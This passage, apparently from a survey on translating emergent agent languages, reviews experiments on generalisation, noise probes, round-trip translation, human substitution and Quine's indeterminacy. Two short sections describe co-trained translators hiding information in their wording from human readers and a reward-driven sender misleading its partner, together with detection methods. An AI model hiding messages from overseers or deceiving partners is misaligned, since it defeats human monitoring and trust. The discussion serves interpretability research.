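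New cases can be as hard for the agents as for the translator. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to talk about 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One agent saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes by asking questions over two rounds. The agents were right about every training object in all three versions of the experiment, which set different limits on vocabulary and memory.

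When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols to identify the whole object. The pairs "14 31" and "40 1" both stood for a red, filled triangle. On objects held back from training, the agents got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time, because they had never agreed on codes for those objects. This rose to 74.4% when the answering agent had only four symbols and no memory of the previous round. Each symbol then had a fixed meaning for each question, so "1" meant blue in answer to a question about colour and triangle in answer to one about shape.

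A table that lists a translation for each whole message could translate the 64-symbol code perfectly for familiar objects but fail on new ones, even if every entry is correct. An investigator should therefore record how well the agents themselves do on each new case.

### Agents that could communicate about noise

A translation can predict the sender's situation correctly and still misdescribe what the agents are signalling. The clearest example is the random noise test mentioned earlier, from *How agents see things* by Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018). They repeated both versions of the photograph game, one in which the two agents saw the same pictures and one in which they saw different pictures of the same kinds of thing. They then tested the best pair of agents from each version on both kinds of photograph pairing and on noise. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

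| Game the agents trained on | Same pictures | Different pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise contains no objects, so the agents can't have needed to recognise any. In more than 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni infer that the agents were comparing the two inputs. A symbol might mean something like "the one with more of a certain texture", and then no noun would translate it correctly.

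The agents' internal representations support the same conclusion. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similarly each agent's network represented each pair of pictures. After successful training on identical pictures, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those in the input. The similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

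Despite these results, the symbols may still have had something to do with objects. Agents trained on identical pictures were still right 72% of the time with different ones, so their symbols must have reflected something that pictures of the same kind share. The agents received the photographs through a fixed vision network. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such experiments can therefore show how a language relates to its input, but not how agents perceive that input.

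A dictionary that matches symbols to objects may fit new photographs well even if it is wrong, so the new cases should include some where the agents should fail if the dictionary is right. For example, if a symbol means "beaver", it shouldn't help the agents tell two patches of noise apart.

### Predicting what the receiver does

The receiver's choices also provide evidence, as in the tests where Lipinski and colleagues composed messages from their dictionary. The investigator writes down what the receiver should do if the translation is right, sends the message, and counts how often the prediction comes true.

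Altering messages makes this test harder to pass by accident, as long as the investigator alters more than one. For example, the faulty dictionary for language B, which translates 1 as red and 2 as blue, correctly predicts what happens when the investigator changes 13 to 23. The mistake shows up only when the investigator also changes 14 to 24.

The biologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi similarly want anyone who claims to translate animal signals to run controlled experiments that measure the animal's response, according to Ynetnews' article *'Talking to animals as people fantasize'*. Paradise and colleagues argue that such experiments may be unnecessary in the early stages, because recordings are so much cheaper. They calculate that if an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, a translator learned from observations on a quarter of the budget will very probably have an average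 error (on a scale from 0 to 1) within about 0.05 of the error of one learned from experiments.

With simulated agents, sending a message takes about as many resources as recording one. The same formula then gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing, so investigators have little reason to avoid experiments. Paradise and colleagues also say that experiments may be especially useful for drawing fine distinctions and for answering questions about what would have happened otherwise.

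Predicting the receiver's response doesn't reveal when a translation is too vague. If the translation of 13 in language A is just "red", the prediction is that the receiver will choose something red. That prediction always comes true, even though the translation leaves out the shape.

### Into English and back

Levy and colleagues proposed a round-trip test that can catch such omissions. One translator turns a message into English, another turns the English back into a message, and the receiver acts on the result. If the English for 13 is "red", the second translator can't tell whether to write 13 or 14. With all four objects on display and equally common, the receiver will be right only half the time. Every object should come up equally often in the test, because if most red objects were circles, the second translator could guess 13 and usually be right.

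As with back-translation, two errors can cancel out. If one translator turns 13 into "blue circle" and the other turns "blue circle" back into 13, the receiver will never make a mistake. Using the translation to predict the receiver's response would expose the error, because the receiver picks the red circle when it gets 13.

Translators that train together can also encode hidden information in their wording. One might write "a red thing" for circles and "one red thing" for squares, and the other could learn to recover the shape from the first word. A person reading the English would not notice. Paraphrasing the English with an independent program before translating it back should remove such signals, and training the two translators separately makes the signals less likely to develop. An investigator can also start from English that a person wrote, as *Translating Neuralese* did when it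 translated recorded human messages for an agent.

### Putting a person in an agent's place

*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people took the place of trained agents. A "lost child" on a grid sent a symbol to a "parent", who then had up to 20 moves to find the child. Of the 106 people recruited, 76 passed the checks and completed the session. Each played 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent, with a trained agent as the partner.

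One group saw nine symbols on screen in an arrangement that agents had learned, where nearby symbols stood for nearby parts of the grid. The other group saw the same arrangement with the meanings assigned at random. Teams took an average of 12.74 moves with the learned meanings and 13.64 with the random ones. The advantage came mainly from rounds where the person was the child, which took an average of 13.09 moves with the learned meanings and 14.54 with the random ones. When the person was the parent, the difference was not statistically significant. We may therefore learn little about one role by testing the other.

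These people had no translation and had to work out the symbols by practice, so the experiment tested how easily people could learn the code. To test a translation, an investigator could give one group the dictionary and give a second group the same dictionary with its entries shuffled. If both groups did equally well, practice or common sense would explain their success.

In a second experiment, people did see a kind of translation. They drove a car through a junction full of other cars they couldn't see, and a program turned the agents' messages into warning triangles that showed where those cars probably were. People did best and with the least mental effort when the agents sent messages at an intermediate rate. The experiment varied how often the agents sent messages, but not whether the translation was right.

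People may also fail to understand a code that has a good translation. Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, started with a code that joins a word for each attribute, then disguised it in several ways. One disguise replaces each letter with the running total of the letters so far. If a = 0, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 3, and the total goes back to 0 after 3, "bcad" becomes "bddc". Changing only the first letter of "bcad", to make "acad", changes every letter of the disguised version, which becomes "accb".

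Perkins had people study codes for coloured shapes and then write codes for three combinations they had not seen. The table shows how often they were right and how long a one-layer LSTM, a common type of neural network, took to learn similar codes. The learning times are scaled so that plain joined words take 1.

| Disguise | People, English abbreviations | People, invented words | Network's learning time |
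|---|---|---|---|
| Letters rearranged in a fixed way | 20% | 4% | 1 |
| Symbols mixed by a random matrix | 4% | 2% | 2.2 |
| Running totals | 2% | 4% | 7 |
| Word order depends on one attribute | 70% | 6% | 1.6 |
| A random code for every object | not tested | not tested | over 20 |

The network clearly used structure that people missed, since it learned every disguised code much faster than random ones. But the comparison is uneven, because Perkins measured how quickly the network learned its training examples, and how well people handled new ones after seeing at most 22 combinations. People also did badly when invented words were joined together without any disguise, so much of their difficulty was learning the vocabulary. Two simpler network designs had still not learned one of the disguises, the running totals, after training for 20 times as long as they needed to learn plain joined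 words.

A short program could undo the running totals using only subtraction, translating that code for people who would never work it out themselves. Someone who takes an agent's place should therefore use the translation rather than the raw messages.

### Why several translations can fit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", because none of these is ever present without the others. Asking whether one gavagai is the same as another doesn't help, because the linguist also has to translate "the same as" and could take it to mean "part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make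 one of them right.

Most rival translations are much easier to eliminate. Language A has 24 possible assignments of messages to objects. One recorded pair, such as message 13 with a red circle, leaves 6 assignments, a second leaves 2, and a third leaves only the right one. Goldwasser and colleagues ran one simulation without any recorded pairs, starting with 100,000 random translators, one of them correct. The average error of the translators that still fitted the messages fell even so as messages accumulated.

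Even the right assignment leaves some meanings ambiguous. In language A, 1 could mean "red" or "not blue", since every object is red or blue. An investigator can test this by sending 13 and offering the receiver a red circle and a green one. The receiver should choose the red circle every time if 1 means "red", but show no preference if it means "not blue", because both circles fit. However, the receiver has never seen green, so its choice may reflect how its network treats unfamiliar inputs, and the agents' past use of 1 may never have determined which of the two it means.

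The philosopher Gareth Evans replied to Quine in 1975 that the way words combine also narrows the choice. If speakers say "white gavagai" when the whole rabbit is white but not when only its foot is, "rabbit" explains their usage better than "part of a rabbit". Quine could answer that "white" might need a different translation too. Replies like Evans's don't refute Quine's argument, which already allowed for any question the linguist might ask the speakers. But if two translations predict the same behaviour in every test, choosing between them won't help anyone predict what the agents will do.

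### What a message conveys and why the sender sent it

Suppose the sender of language A earns a reward whenever the receiver picks the red circle, even if the target is something else. It may then send 13 when the target is a blue square. "Red circle" is still the right translation, because the receiver will understand the message that way. But the translation doesn't reveal that the sender is misleading its partner.

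Denamganaï separates truths that a conversation settles, such as what a user asked for, from truths about the model's processing, such as what it plans or intends. Even a flawless translation of agents' messages provides only the conversation, so an investigator might still not know what either side wants, just as when reading a conversation in plain English.

To find out why a sender chose a message, an investigator has to change the sender's circumstances. Denamganaï tested whether a hint had caused a language model's answer by running the model again without the hint. In the example with the red circle, an investigator could keep the target the same and change which choice earns the sender a reward. If the sender stops sending 13 for blue squares, the reward was the reason. This method works only for causes that the investigator thinks to test.
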